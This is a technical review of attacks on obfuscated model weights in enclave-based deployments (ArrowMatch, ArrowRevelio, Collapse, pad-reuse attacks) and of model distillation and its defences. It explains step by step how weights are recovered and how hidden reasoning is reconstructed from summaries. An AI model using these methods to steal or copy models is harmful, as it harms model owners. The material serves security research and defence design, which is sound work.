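Suppose a public base model contains the column (3, 4), and the owner's fine-tuning changes it to (3.1, 3.9). The cosine between the two is 0.9996. If the owner multiplies the private column by a secret 5, the GPU holds (15.5, 19.5), and the cosine is still 0.9996 because scaling changes only the column's length. Moving the column to a different place in the matrix doesn't change the cosine either. Another public column, such as (4, −3), has a cosine of only 0.03 with the disguised column, so an attacker can easily tell which public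 column it came from.

Real columns have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but fine-tuning changes their direction only slightly. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three models and measured the cosine distance between columns, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. On average, a private column was 0.0006 from the public column it came from, 0.80 from the next-closest public column and 0.995 from a random one. The weights change so little because the private model still relies on the public model's general abilities.

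The ArrowMatch attack pairs each obfuscated column with the public column closest to it in direction, which reveals the secret order. It then rescales each column to the length of its public match and trains the result on a small labelled dataset, less than 1% of the size of the original training set. Because the attacker can identify each column separately, a matrix with 4,096 columns takes about 16.8 million comparisons instead of 4,096! guesses.

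Wang and colleagues tested ArrowMatch on BERT, a vision transformer and two sizes of GPT-2. At least 99.98% of the pairings were correct in the three models for which they report them. The table shows the surrogate models' average accuracy as a multiple of the black-box baseline. Tempo is another scheme that scales and reorders weights.

| Scheme | Surrogate trained on the weights as stored | Surrogate built with ArrowMatch |
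|---|---|---|
| SOTER | 0.62 | 1.68 |
| TSQP | 0.62 | 1.64 |
| TransLinkGuard | 0.68 | 1.68 |
| Tempo | 0.62 | 1.68 |
| ShadowNet | 0.65 | 1.67 |

With no protection, the figure was 1.70. The middle column helps explain why these schemes had looked safe. Designers often tested them against a thief who trained the stored weights without trying to undo the disguise. Li and colleagues, for example, had concluded that TransLinkGuard gives comprehensive protection before and during use.

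TSQP adds a training penalty for similarity between the private and public weights, to move them apart. But a penalty strong enough to hide the connection would also damage the model's accuracy, so the benefit was small. Fine-tuning with LoRA made no real difference. ArrowMatch still reached 1.66 to 1.70 times the baseline against the same five schemes, compared with 1.75 for unprotected weights.

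### ArrowCloak hides the directions

The owner can turn the columns by adding something to them. ArrowCloak, the defence that Wang and colleagues propose in the same paper, adds a different multiple of one secret vector v to every column:

w̃ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

The numbers pᵢ and qᵢ are secret, and v is a secret mixture of the private columns. The owner then shuffles the result. Removing the mask takes little computation because the enclave multiplies the input by v only once and reuses the product for every column.

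For example, suppose the private columns are (3, 4, 1) and (4, −3, 2), which are almost at right angles, and v is (0, 0, 10). If the owner adds 2v to the first column and 5v to the second without scaling either, the GPU holds (3, 4, 21) and (4, −3, 52). The cosine between the first column and its original falls from 1 to 0.42, so comparing directions with a public model is much less reliable.

ArrowCloak reduced ArrowMatch's surrogates to 1.10 times the baseline on average, with individual results from 0.90 to 1.33. The best earlier scheme allowed 1.65.

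Wang and colleagues also argued that no efficient attack should exist, by comparing the problem with Learning With Errors (LWE). In LWE, someone has to solve many linear equations whose answers contain small random errors and wrap around at a fixed number. Ordinary algebra would solve the equations without the errors, but nobody knows an efficient method that works with them. Wang and colleagues wrote the attacker's problem in a similar form:

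public weights = obfuscated weights × secret matrix + (public weights − private weights)

The last term, the change made by fine-tuning, serves as the random errors. The researchers checked that these changes followed a bell curve and were large enough after conversion to whole numbers.

### Pads drawn from a small stock

In February 2026, Saini and colleagues published an attack that doesn't need a public base model. It exploits the shortcut mentioned earlier, in which the enclave of a design like TransLinkGuard mixes its one-time pads from a small stored set.

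Saini and colleagues measured how much time the shortcut saves for LLaMA-3 8B on a server with SGX. When the enclave used a fresh pad each time and had to compute its effect on the spot, the model took 187 seconds to produce its first token after a 128-token prompt. When the enclave stored ten pads with their effects and mixed them in random proportions, the model took 3.61 seconds. With eight requests at once, it produced 0.5 tokens per second with fresh pads and 18.6 with mixed ones. The ten pads and their effects took up about 0.7 MB per block, compared with 224 MB for the matrix.

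Mixed pads look random but follow a pattern. Suppose the enclave stores only the pad (7, 1, 2), makes new pads by multiplying it by random numbers, and reorders everything as third, first, second. Every pad then leaves the enclave as a multiple of (2, 7, 1). If the input (1, 0, 0) comes back as (6, 22, 3), subtracting three times (2, 7, 1) leaves (0, 1, 0), which shows the device owner that the first number moves to second place.

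With ten stored pads, the pattern has ten dimensions instead of one, which is still very few for data with 14,336 numbers. In the researchers' simulations, the attack always failed with fewer than ten observations of the pads and always worked with ten or more. Storing more pads, or mixing a random selection of them each time, only delayed the attack.

Recovering the secrets of one LLaMA-3 8B block took about 6.2 minutes on a single processor thread. At that rate, all 32 blocks would take a little over three hours. One block of a model with 405 billion weights took about 101 minutes. The reconstructed LLaMA model had the same score as the original, 82.34%, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the enclave.

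This attack depends on two conditions. The first is that the enclave reuses pads. The researchers attacked their own simulation of the protocol, and a version of TransLinkGuard with independent pads would resist the attack. The owner could prepare independent pads on a server, but the customer would have to store 2.4 MB of pads for every token, as calculated earlier.

The second condition is that the device owner can send the enclave chosen inputs in place of the GPU's real results. An enclave could try to detect this by checking the GPU's work. SOTER does this with ten stored test inputs and with new tests made by mixing them, so the new tests follow the same kind of pattern. Saini and colleagues showed that a device owner can learn to recognise the tests, answer them correctly and tamper with everything else. SOTER's reported 99.9% detection rate therefore doesn't apply to an attacker who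 can tell tests from real data.

### Finding the shared mask

ArrowCloak's protection lasted about a year. In August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues) presented ArrowRevelio, an attack that finds the shared mask and removes it.

The small example already shows the weakness. The masked columns (3, 4, 21) and (4, −3, 52) have a cosine similarity of 0.97, although the original columns were almost at right angles. Both now point mostly along the third coordinate, which reveals the direction of the mask. Ignoring that coordinate leaves (3, 4) and (4, −3), which match the first two numbers of the original columns.

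In a real matrix, ArrowRevelio finds the direction in which the obfuscated columns vary most. In the layers that Liu and colleagues measured, this direction was always within 0.032 degrees of the true mask direction. The attack removes it from both the public and the obfuscated columns, then matches what remains of the obfuscated columns to what remains of the public ones. It then uses the public columns to estimate how much of the mask to subtract from each obfuscated column. The attack took 11.5 seconds for BERT. Unlike ArrowMatch, it required no labelled data or queries to the protected model.

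Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and task, including medical image analysis and image generation, and matched between 99.92% and 100% of the columns. The three classifiers they recovered behaved much like the originals:

| Model and task | Original's accuracy | Recovered model's accuracy | How often the two agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
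| BERT, SST-2 | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

ArrowCloak's hardness argument should have ruled this out, but Liu and colleagues found several errors in it. The most serious is that the argument runs in the wrong direction. Showing that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as LWE requires a proof that any method for breaking ArrowCloak would also solve LWE. Wang and colleagues only rewrote ArrowCloak to resemble LWE, but an easy problem can be written in the same form as a hard one.

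The conversion to whole numbers also breaks the equation. For example, multiplying each number in 6 = 2 × 3 by 10 gives 60 on the left but 20 × 30 = 600 on the right. LWE also requires random equations with independent errors, whereas ArrowCloak's equations and errors both depend on the private weights.

All 73 of BERT's protected layers passed the bell-curve check, but only one of the 48 in the vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100 did. The attack still matched every column in BERT.

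Chiang and colleagues had criticised the same argument a few weeks earlier in *MOSAIC*, a preprint of 31 July 2026 about outsourcing AI computations with masks. According to Liu and colleagues, the criticism is that someone could distinguish ArrowCloak's output from the output it would produce if independent random noise replaced the fine-tuning changes. This undermines the proof but does not show how to recover the weights.

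### Would more masks help?

An owner could hide the columns better by mixing several secret vectors into them instead of one, which raises the rank of the mask. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT with SST-2. Each column in most of BERT's matrices has 768 numbers. The table's last column compares how much arithmetic the enclave does to remove the mask with how much it would do to run all the protected matrices itself.

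| Secret vectors | Columns matched | Agreement with the original model | Enclave's arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The attacker can still work out the order of the columns, but can't separate the private weights from the mask in the directions that the mask covers. The copy gets worse as the mask covers more directions. Agreement on SST-2 eventually falls to 48%, which is no better than guessing because SST-2 has only two possible answers. But by then, removing the mask takes as much work as running the matrices inside the enclave, so there is no reason to use the GPU.

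The intermediate settings may also be weaker than they look, because the attacker in this test used no training data. Fine-tuning the damaged copy on a few hundred labelled examples might restore some of its accuracy.

### Comparing several versions of the same weights

SOTER, LoRO and ArrowCloak change how they obfuscate the weights from time to time, and Zhou and colleagues found that this can make the weights easier to recover.

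Suppose one version's mask hides the third number in each column, as in the example above, and the next version's mask hides the first. An attacker who has saved both versions can read the first two numbers from one and the last two from the other, which gives all three, apart from any scaling. A higher-rank mask hides more of each version, but the attacker can still recover the hidden parts from other versions.

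Collapse, an attack Zhou and colleagues published in September 2026, targets the general form (W + S + L)DΠ, which covers every combination of the four building blocks described earlier. Reordering and scaling the columns doesn't change their directions, a sparse mask changes only a few of their numbers, and a low-rank mask affects only a few directions. Each column therefore keeps most of its original direction even when an owner uses all four.

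Collapse first compares four or more saved versions to line up their columns and remove the low-rank masks. It then uses a public base model to help restore the original order, estimate the scaling and find the numbers that the sparse mask changed. Finally, it trains the result on labelled data amounting to at most 1% of the original training set.

The tests used BERT, a vision transformer and two Qwen2.5 models, the larger with 1.5 billion weights.

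| What the attacker has | Surrogate's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weights obfuscated by NNSplitter | 90.5% |
| Weights obfuscated by LoRO | 90.6% |
| Weights obfuscated by TSQP | 90.5% |
| Weights obfuscated by TransLinkGuard | 90.6% |
| Weights obfuscated by ArrowCloak | 90.3% |
| Weights obfuscated by all four building blocks | 90.0% |
| The true weights | 91.1% |
| Only the public base model | 62.5% |

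Collapse therefore reached about 1.45 times the black-box baseline, compared with 1.46 for someone who had the true weights. Each accuracy comes from a single run, but chance is unlikely to explain results this consistent across schemes.

The baseline looks weak. On SST-2, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored only 51.2%, close to guessing, although it started from public weights and had roughly 670 labelled film reviews to train on. A better-trained baseline would lower both ratios, but it wouldn't change the more important finding that obfuscation reduced the attacker's score by only about one percentage point.

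Zhou and colleagues also comment on two schemes they did not test. GroupCover mixes groups of columns, which hides individual directions better, but it chooses the groups by similarity, so a public base model may help an attacker guess which columns belong together. ShadowNet puts its masks on the GPU among the disguised weights, which gives the attacker extra information.

### Defences that are still standing

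Zhou and colleagues propose an extended scheme that mixes columns in pairs. For example, the owner can replace two columns w₁ and w₂ with w₁ + 3w₂ and 2w₁ + 7w₂. If the true outputs for the original columns are 5 and 4, the GPU returns 5 + 12 = 17 and 10 + 28 = 38. The enclave recovers the true outputs by computing 7 × 17 − 3 × 38 = 5 and 38 − 2 × 17 = 4. The scheme also mixes the rows, so neither the rows nor the columns keep their original directions. It can also add sparse and low-rank masks.

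Against this scheme, Collapse's surrogates averaged 1.00 times the baseline, with the nine individual results ranging from 0.78 to 1.31. The average slightly overstates the protection, because an attacker who does worse with the obfuscated weights than without them can discard them. Counting every result below 1 as 1 raises the average to 1.06.

A more serious limitation is that nobody adapted the attack to the new defence. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that the scheme is secure. ArrowCloak had a similarly good result, 1.10, against an attack designed for older schemes, but then failed against an attack designed for ArrowCloak itself. The extended scheme needs testing by someone who knows how it mixes the weights and looks for anything the mixing leaves unchanged.

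Amulet presents an information-theoretic proof that the obfuscated weights reveal nothing about the originals. This is a stronger claim than ArrowCloak's hardness argument, which is only that an attack would take too long. An information-theoretic proof would hold even against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

The claim is plausible for a single matrix. Amulet multiplies the weights on both sides by secret matrices that mix all the numbers. If the original matrix is square and invertible, any other invertible matrix of the same size could have produced the same disguised matrix with different secrets. An attacker who sees only the disguised matrix therefore can't tell which original produced it, although some secrets may be more likely than others.

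A complete proof has to cover everything on the GPU at once. Neighbouring layers in Amulet share a secret matrix, and ArrowCloak was broken because its columns shared a secret. Multiplying the weights of two neighbouring linear layers in Amulet cancels their shared secret, but doesn't immediately expose anything because the product is still disguised on both sides. No published attack seems to target Amulet.

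### Does the attacker need a public base model?

The attacks make different assumptions, and the most important is whether the attacker has the public model from which the owner started.

| Attack | What the disguise leaves unchanged | Public base model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArrowMatch | Directions of columns or rows | Needed | A small labelled dataset |
| ArrowRevelio | One mask direction shared by all columns | Needed | None |
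| Collapse | Directions outside the masks | Needed for the last stage | A small labelled dataset, and several versions if the scheme uses low-rank masks |
| Saini and colleagues' attack | The pattern in reused pads | Not needed | Reused pads and chosen inputs to the enclave |

A company that fine-tunes an open model such as Llama should assume that reordering, scaling and light masking won't protect its weights. The first three attacks were tested only on models with up to about 1.5 billion weights, but they work because fine-tuning changes weights very little, which is probably true of larger models too. Very long retraining might turn the columns further, but nobody has established how much would be enough to stop the attacks. The company could instead keep its private adapters in the enclave and leave the public weights on the GPU undisguised.

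A company that trained its model from scratch is better protected. Liu and colleagues repeated their attack on GPT-2 using an independently trained model with the same architecture as the reference. ArrowRevelio matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the copy scored 51.8% on SST-2, close to guessing. Wang and colleagues also accept that lighter schemes than ArrowCloak may still be viable when no base model is available.

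A company whose weights are all private and won't fit in a small enclave needs obfuscation most, but it also has to consider what else it has published. If it releases an early version of a model and later trains that version further, an attacker could use the release as the reference for recovering the private weights. The attacker can also tell whether a candidate reference is the right one by scoring how clearly its columns match the obfuscated ones. Liu and colleagues' score was 0.805 for the correct GPT-2 model and 0.009 for the unrelated one.

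Changing the obfuscation can still hurt this company, because the first part of Collapse compares saved versions of the obfuscated weights and doesn't need a public model. An attacker could use it to remove low-rank masks that change between versions, leaving only the sparse mask, the scaling and the secret order. It is unclear how much protection those would give on their own.

### What the attacks mean for DistilLock

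None of these researchers tested DistilLock, but it only reorders the weights, which is one of the simplest forms of obfuscation they studied. The closest evidence comes from TransLinkGuard, which also relies on reordering and gave almost no protection against ArrowMatch or Collapse.

If the teacher comes from a public base model, the matching step should work on DistilLock directly. The secret order π moves whole rows of W_q, W_k, W_v, W_1 and W_3, and whole columns of W_o and W_2. Rows are as easy to recognise by direction as columns. Because DistilLock doesn't scale or mask the weights, putting them back in order would give the attacker the exact private weights without any training.

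DistilLock also uses the same order throughout the model. Llama 3.1 8B has 224 large matrices in its blocks, so an attacker could try to determine the order from each one and use the results from some to correct mistakes in others.

This attack would require only the files and the public model, so a thief who copied the disk but never had access to a working enclave could carry it out. That is the kind of thief DistilLock is best suited to stop. DistilLock's own theft experiment doesn't contradict this, because the thief in it used the permuted weights as stored. TransLinkGuard scored 0.68 in the same kind of test, and 1.68 once the attacker used ArrowMatch.

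If no model related to the teacher is public, the matching attacks probably fail, and a thief with only the files will find the weights much harder to recover. An authorised customer still has the permuted embeddings that leave DistilLock's enclave. Saini and colleagues point out the same weakness in TransLinkGuard, where an attacker can read the first block's order from the embeddings. In DistilLock, the embeddings expose the order of every block, not just the first. The customer doesn't need to exploit reused pads, because the enclave has already removed the pad from these embeddings.

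The newer defences, ArrowCloak's mask and Zhou and colleagues' pairwise mixing, would be hard to add to DistilLock, which relies on data passing from block to block without the enclave's help. With either one, the enclave would have to correct the GPU's results throughout the model, which would increase the number of crossings between the enclave and the GPU from four to hundreds.

Replacing the permutation with a secret rotation might not protect the weights. Unlike a permutation, a rotation mixes all the numbers that represent a token. It leaves their root mean square unchanged, so it could pass through normalisation if the owner first merged the learned scales into the neighbouring weights. But rotating all the columns of W_q together also preserves the angles between them, so someone with the public base model could compare its W_q with the rotated one and calculate the rotation. A customer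 without that model could still save the rotated embeddings and run the teacher with them.

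## Can the model still be copied through its answers?

An enclave can hide a model's weights, but a customer could still train a copy on the model's answers, even if every attack on the obfuscated weights failed. DistilLock's authorised customers choose their own texts and receive correct logits for them, and distillation needs nothing else from the teacher. A fully shielded teacher that returns logits has the same weakness.

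### What logits reveal

A model that returns only text reveals one token per position. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits. Logits give a score for every token in the vocabulary, which takes 256 KB per position at two bytes per score. The full logits for a million tokens would fill 256 GB, so a customer who wants to train a second student model might save only the highest scores or train both students at the same time.

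Logits also reveal part of the model itself. The output layer turns d numbers into a much longer list of scores, so the scores can't vary freely. Suppose a toy model has d = 2 and a four-word vocabulary, and its output layer has the rows (1, 1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 2, 1). Three different inputs might give these logits:

| Numbers entering the output layer | Logits |
|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (3, 4, 2, −2) |
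| (1, 2) | (1, 3, 4, 1) |
| (2, −1) | (2, 1, −2, −3) |

The third list of logits is the first minus the second, and any other list from this model will also be a combination of those two. Someone who sees only the logits can therefore work out that d is 2 and recover the output layer, apart from an unknown mixing of its rows.

For Llama 3.1 8B, d is 4,096, so three texts of 2,048 tokens would provide enough logits. The output layer has about 525 million weights, or 6.5% of the model. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) cites a 2024 attack in which Carlini and colleagues used carefully chosen queries to extract such layers from commercial language models.

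This attack adds little against DistilLock, because the customer already has the output layer in permuted form. It matters more for a fully shielded model, whose owner expects no weights to leave the enclave. But the other layers stay hidden, and someone who wants the model's abilities would gain more from distillation.

### How good are the copies?

Alpaca, the training set in DistilLock's experiment, came from black-box distillation. According to Jiang, the Alpaca project trained LLaMA-7B on 52,000 instructions and answers generated by GPT-3.5. The project had only GPT-3.5's text, not its logits.

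Three studies from 2026 compare teachers with their copies. Jiang trained a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct student on written answers from Qwen3-14B. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, trained Llama 3.2 3B on the written reasoning of a teacher with 7 billion weights. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, used logits from Qwen2.5-7B together with the correct answers. HumanEval+ tests programming, and the other tests cover mathematics.

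| Study | What the copier collected | Test | Teacher | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang | 10,000 written answers | MATH-500 | 78.4% | 67.8% |
| Jiang | The same answers | HumanEval+ | 98.8% | 91.5% |
| Allouah and colleagues | Written reasoning | GSM8K | 87.2% | 57% |
| Allouah and colleagues | Written reasoning | MATH | 61.8% | 15% |
| Fang and colleagues | Logits | MATH-500 | 53.8% | 52.6% |

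A high score doesn't mean the copy learned everything from the teacher. Jiang's student was already a capable model, and the main results leave out its score before training. Fang and colleagues give a clearer comparison because they also trained students on the correct answers alone. Adding the teacher's logits raised the average scores of three Qwen students by 2 to 5 percentage points on two mathematics tests, but gave two Llama students no average gain on GSM8K.

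Logits therefore helped only modestly when correct answers were already available. A copier without them, for example in a specialised medical field, depends much more on the teacher model.

### A hosted service and a device without a connection

AI companies reported distillation campaigns against their hosted models in 2026. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) summarises statements by Anthropic and Google. According to Anthropic, attackers used many accounts in different locations, which made related queries hard to connect. Some attackers had Anthropic's model grade their own model's answers during training, instead of copying the answers Anthropic's model gave.

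In September 2026, three US agencies called such campaigns "industrial-scale" in the title of a joint advisory. But individual accusations can be hard to settle. In early 2025, critics accused DeepSeek of copying American models. The accusation was later rebutted but resurfaced in 2026.

Javaheri and colleagues think providers currently detect these campaigns only afterwards, by looking at many queries together. Blocking a whole subject can stop them sooner. They cite Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5's refusal to answer cybersecurity questions foiled a rival's attempt to copy its skills in that field.

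A device owner doesn't need fake accounts to copy the model through its answers. The model owner can't look for suspicious prompts, because the device owner chose a local model to keep those prompts private. There are also no rate limits unless the enclave enforces them.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Vulnerable Are Edge LLMs?* that a device's speed and energy use limit the number of queries. This is a real obstacle on a phone that has to write every answer, but a much smaller one on a GPU that only scores finished texts, as in DistilLock. At the earlier estimate of 0.6 seconds per 2,048-token text for Llama 3.2 3B, a GPU could score nearly 300 million tokens a day, not counting the enclave's overhead. Scoring the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, at about 200 tokens each, would take around seven minutes.

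### What could the enclave restrict?

An enclave could count inputs and stop answering at a limit, but copying the model may take fewer inputs than honest use. Ding and colleagues trained small student models on 1,000 answers from a Qwen model. They grouped possible questions by meaning and wrote new ones for each group, so that few questions overlapped.

A student with 1.7 billion weights then scored 84.4 on a measure of how closely its text matched reference answers in wording and meaning. With ordinary questions the score was 78.0, and the compressed teacher scored 84.3. In a separate test with 100 to 400 questions, most of the improvement came within the first 300. These scores don't show that the student could solve the same problems as the teacher. Still, a legitimate DistilLock run on Alpaca would need about 52,000 inputs. A limit that allowed it would also allow a lot of copying,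 and the customer could reuse the saved logits without adding to the count.

The enclave could instead return only text or the few highest scores. In the earlier tea example, the two highest scores would show that "mug" is a good alternative to "cup", but not that "bowl" is more plausible than "hammer". Either restriction would weaken the authorised student as much as the unauthorised one. Without logits, a Qwen student in Fang and colleagues' tests would lose the 2 to 5 points mentioned above. Writing text would also take the teacher much longer than scoring it.

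DistilLock, as designed, can't restrict answers this way because the GPU computes the logits. The enclave would have to run the output layer itself, which takes about 1 GB of memory for Llama 3.1 8B. Restricting answers also doesn't prevent copying. *Robust Privacy* (2026) tested an attack on an image classifier that needed only the top label for each picture. Adding noise to the classifier reduced the copy's accuracy, but also the classifier's own.

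Restricting inputs to an approved task is more useful when the owner mainly wants to protect the model's other abilities. For instance, a program in the enclave could accept medical notes and reject programming questions, but someone trying to copy the medical skill would still pass the check. The program would also sometimes reject an unusual but legitimate note, and the owner couldn't look at that note to correct the mistake.

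The enclave could also train the student itself and release only the finished student, so the logits would never leave the enclave. A customer who wanted a second student would need a second training run, which the owner's key service could refuse. This would limit reuse far better than counting inputs, but no published system seems to do it yet.

Honest customers could no longer use their own training program or inspect the logits when training goes badly. They would also need enough protected memory for both models. The Llama teacher and student discussed earlier need about 26 GB, not counting activations, and fast training would require a confidential GPU. A customer with that hardware could run the whole teacher in protected memory, so the owner wouldn't need DistilLock's obfuscation.

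Even then, the customer could train further students on the finished smaller model's answers instead of the original teacher's.

### Can misleading logits stop distillation?

Ye, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Distillation Box*, proposed an image classifier that anyone could use but only key holders could distil. The key is a picture of random noise. An authorised user blends it into each training image:

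x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)κ

Here x is the image, κ is the key, and λ sets how much of the original image remains. The owner trains the classifier to give useful scores for blended images. For ordinary images, the classifier gives the right label but misleading scores for the other classes. Ye and colleagues report that student models trained on these misleading scores can do worse than students trained without a teacher.

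A copier can get around this by keeping the right labels and ignoring the scores. The scheme also doesn't protect against authorised users, who could distil more students than agreed or pass the key to someone else.

Fang and colleagues' defence is designed for language models that return logits. It multiplies them by a fixed matrix,

M = I + AB

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and AB is a low-rank correction. The owner trains this correction with two aims. The correct next token should keep a high score, and the logits should push a stand-in student in a different direction from the originals during training. The table gives averages over four distillation methods, calculated from the paper's results for students of three sizes.

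| Test and student | Correct answers only | With original logits | With defended logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 3B | 68.4% | 73.7% | 71.1% |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 58.8% | 63.0% | 54.6% |
| GSM8K, 0.5B | 36.5% | 40.1% | 37.0% |
| MATH-500, 3B | 49.4% | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| MATH-500, 1.5B | 31.8% | 33.7% | 29.4% |
| MATH-500, 0.5B | 20.8% | 24.2% | 18.5% |

On GSM8K, the largest student still did better with the defended logits than without any. On MATH-500, the defended logits harmed all three students, but a copier who noticed this could discard them and train on the correct answers. The largest student would then lose 2.3 points instead of 6.7. The defence lowered the teacher's accuracy on MATH-500 by 3.4 points, from 53.8% to 50.4%, which is more than this copier's student would lose.

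Fang and colleagues prove that M can't add useful information to the logits. But M is the identity plus a low-rank correction, which is normally reversible, so it normally doesn't remove any information either. The protection therefore probably comes from disrupting the usual training methods. Someone who worked out M could restore the original logits, perhaps with the help of a public base model. Fang and colleagues tested four distillation methods, but not this attack.

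In DistilLock, the owner could apply the defence by multiplying the output layer by M before delivery, and the GPU would then produce defended logits without another crossing. But the authorised student would receive the same logits, so the owner would be damaging the service it had sold.

### Can the teacher write text that is hard to learn from?

Most other defences change the teacher's text. Jiang tested nine versions against a copier who trained on the answers as they arrived. Some paraphrased the answers, some replaced 5% to 30% of them with wrong ones, and others shortened them or removed the reasoning. In 26 of the 27 combinations of defence and test, the copy kept at least 93% of the score it reached with no defence.

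Removing the reasoning was the exception. It cut the student's MATH-500 score from 67.8% to 31.4%, but it also cut the teacher's from 78.4% to 12.6%. The teacher's drop is odd, because the teacher had solved the problems before the filter removed its reasoning. The filter may have damaged many of the final answers too, which would help explain why the student did so badly. The student did worse than before distillation, so a copier would do better not to train on the data.

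Savani and colleagues introduced antidistillation sampling in 2025. As the teacher model generates an answer, the method uses a small stand-in student model to estimate how much each possible next token would help someone copy the teacher, then makes the most helpful tokens less likely.

Allouah and colleagues tested the defence against a copier who gives more weight to useful examples. The copier checks progress on a small set of problems. An example gets a high value v if a training step on it would improve the student's results on those problems, and its weight is proportional to exp(ηv). If η is 1 and two examples have values of 1 and −1, the first gets 88% of their combined weight. This method gives little weight to answers that the defence has ruined, such as one that repeats the word "raiding" over and over.

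They also propose a cheaper defence, Product-of-Experts, which mixes the teacher's probabilities with those of the stand-in student:

p ∝ p_teacher^(1−γ) × p_student^γ

For example, suppose the teacher gives one next step a probability of 90% and another 10%, while the small student gives them 10% and 90%. With γ = 0.65, the defended teacher gives the first step a probability of only 34%. It is therefore less likely to write the steps that the student has not yet learned.

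The results on GSM8K were as follows.

| Defence | Teacher | Copy with equal weights | Copy with adaptive weights | Time to write answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% | 1.0 |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.9 |
| Product-of-Experts | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.6 |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the accuracy of the adaptive copier's model by about 5 points, the same amount that the teacher lost. This copier didn't ask any new questions or rewrite any answers, so a more determined one could probably recover more accuracy. The method can also have other drawbacks for honest users. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that it can make a teacher switch to another language while reasoning about a question in English.

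Javaheri and colleagues tested what happens when the copier continues training the student with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems many times and its correct attempts become more likely. They used three strengths of antidistillation sampling, which reduced the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, the students trained on the two weaker settings did almost as well as one trained on undefended answers. The strongest setting still hurt the student, but mainly because the teacher itself performed so badly.

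They also tested the protection that commercial services use, showing a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. They used a weak, openly available model to expand the summaries into full-length reasoning, then trained the student on the result. After reinforcement learning, students trained on these reconstructions performed about as well as students trained on the real reasoning. This was true for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, whose hidden reasoning the researchers had extracted with another attack for comparison.

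The student models in these experiments had at most 3 billion weights and were tested only on mathematics, where a program can check each answer. This kind of reinforcement learning would be harder to use to teach a student a hospital's writing style, because no program can reliably mark a case note as correct.

Some newer defences change the style of the answers. One prompt in *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) tells the teacher to discuss an unrelated subject before solving the problem, then drop it with a phrase such as "Moving on." A copier might get around this by cutting the digression. An earlier method, *DOGe* (2025), retrains the teacher's last layer to make its text harder to imitate. Allouah and colleagues note that its designers didn't test it against an adaptive copier.

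*Answer-then-Edit* (2026) proposes giving authorised users the original reasoning and everyone else an edited version. It suggests that preventing distillation may have to rely partly on access control and monitoring. This is difficult for a model on a customer's device, because the likely copier is already an authorised user.

DistilLock couldn't use most of these methods. Antidistillation sampling, Product-of-Experts and edited reasoning all change the text a teacher generates, but DistilLock's teacher only scores text that the customer supplies.

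### Tracing a copy afterwards

An owner who can't prevent copying may still be able to prove that it happened, by using a watermark. This is a hidden pattern in the teacher's answers that a student learns when it trains on them. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite the teacher's reasoning to include such a pattern, and reports detecting it in students with essentially no false alarms.

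Javaheri and colleagues are sceptical about subtle patterns in text because rephrasing often removes them. A copier who thoroughly reconstructs the answers might therefore remove the watermark too. Allouah and colleagues found that Ma and colleagues' rewriting can noticeably reduce the quality of the reasoning that honest users see.

An owner may be able to detect copying without a watermark. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) uses mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. It trains one such model to imitate the suspected teacher and another to imitate the suspected student, then compares which experts the two models use. The method needs only text and was right in every case when the teacher was DeepSeek-R1 and the students were versions of OLMoE-1B-7B. An owner would need tests on many more model families before relying on it to accuse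 someone.

Lyu and colleagues' hardware fingerprints, described earlier, could show which device a copy came from. With a step of 0.1, two devices might change the logits from the tea example like this:

| | cup | mug | bowl | hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 |
| Device A | 5.1 | 3.9 | 1.9 | −2.9 |
| Device B | 4.9 | 3.9 | 2.1 | −2.9 |

The changes are too small to affect the ranking here, but they are the same for every input, so the owner can find them by comparing the student's logits with the original teacher's.

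Lyu and colleagues tried to remove the fingerprint from a student that encodes pictures:

| Treatment | Devices identified correctly |
|---|---|
| 50 more rounds of training on the same dataset | 100% |
| 50 more rounds on a different dataset | about 90% |
| Noise added to the student's output | about 70% |

The 50 rounds on a different dataset were more than the 30 that had produced the student. The noise also made pictures reconstructed from the student's output less similar to the originals, lowering their similarity score from about 60% to 54%.

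These results come from copiers who didn't know about the fingerprint. A copier who knew about it could combine logits from several devices. Averaging the logits from the two devices above gives 5.0 for "cup" and 2.0 for "bowl", which removes the fingerprint wherever the devices differ. The remaining changes match both devices equally well. Lyu and colleagues didn't test this attack. They also derived all their device identities from different parts of one chip's output, so they haven't yet shown how well the method distinguishes separate chips.

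The method may be difficult to use on a language model offered as an online service, because the owner needs the suspected student's logits and many services return only text. A watermark in the text would then be more practical, but DistilLock's teacher generates no text to watermark.

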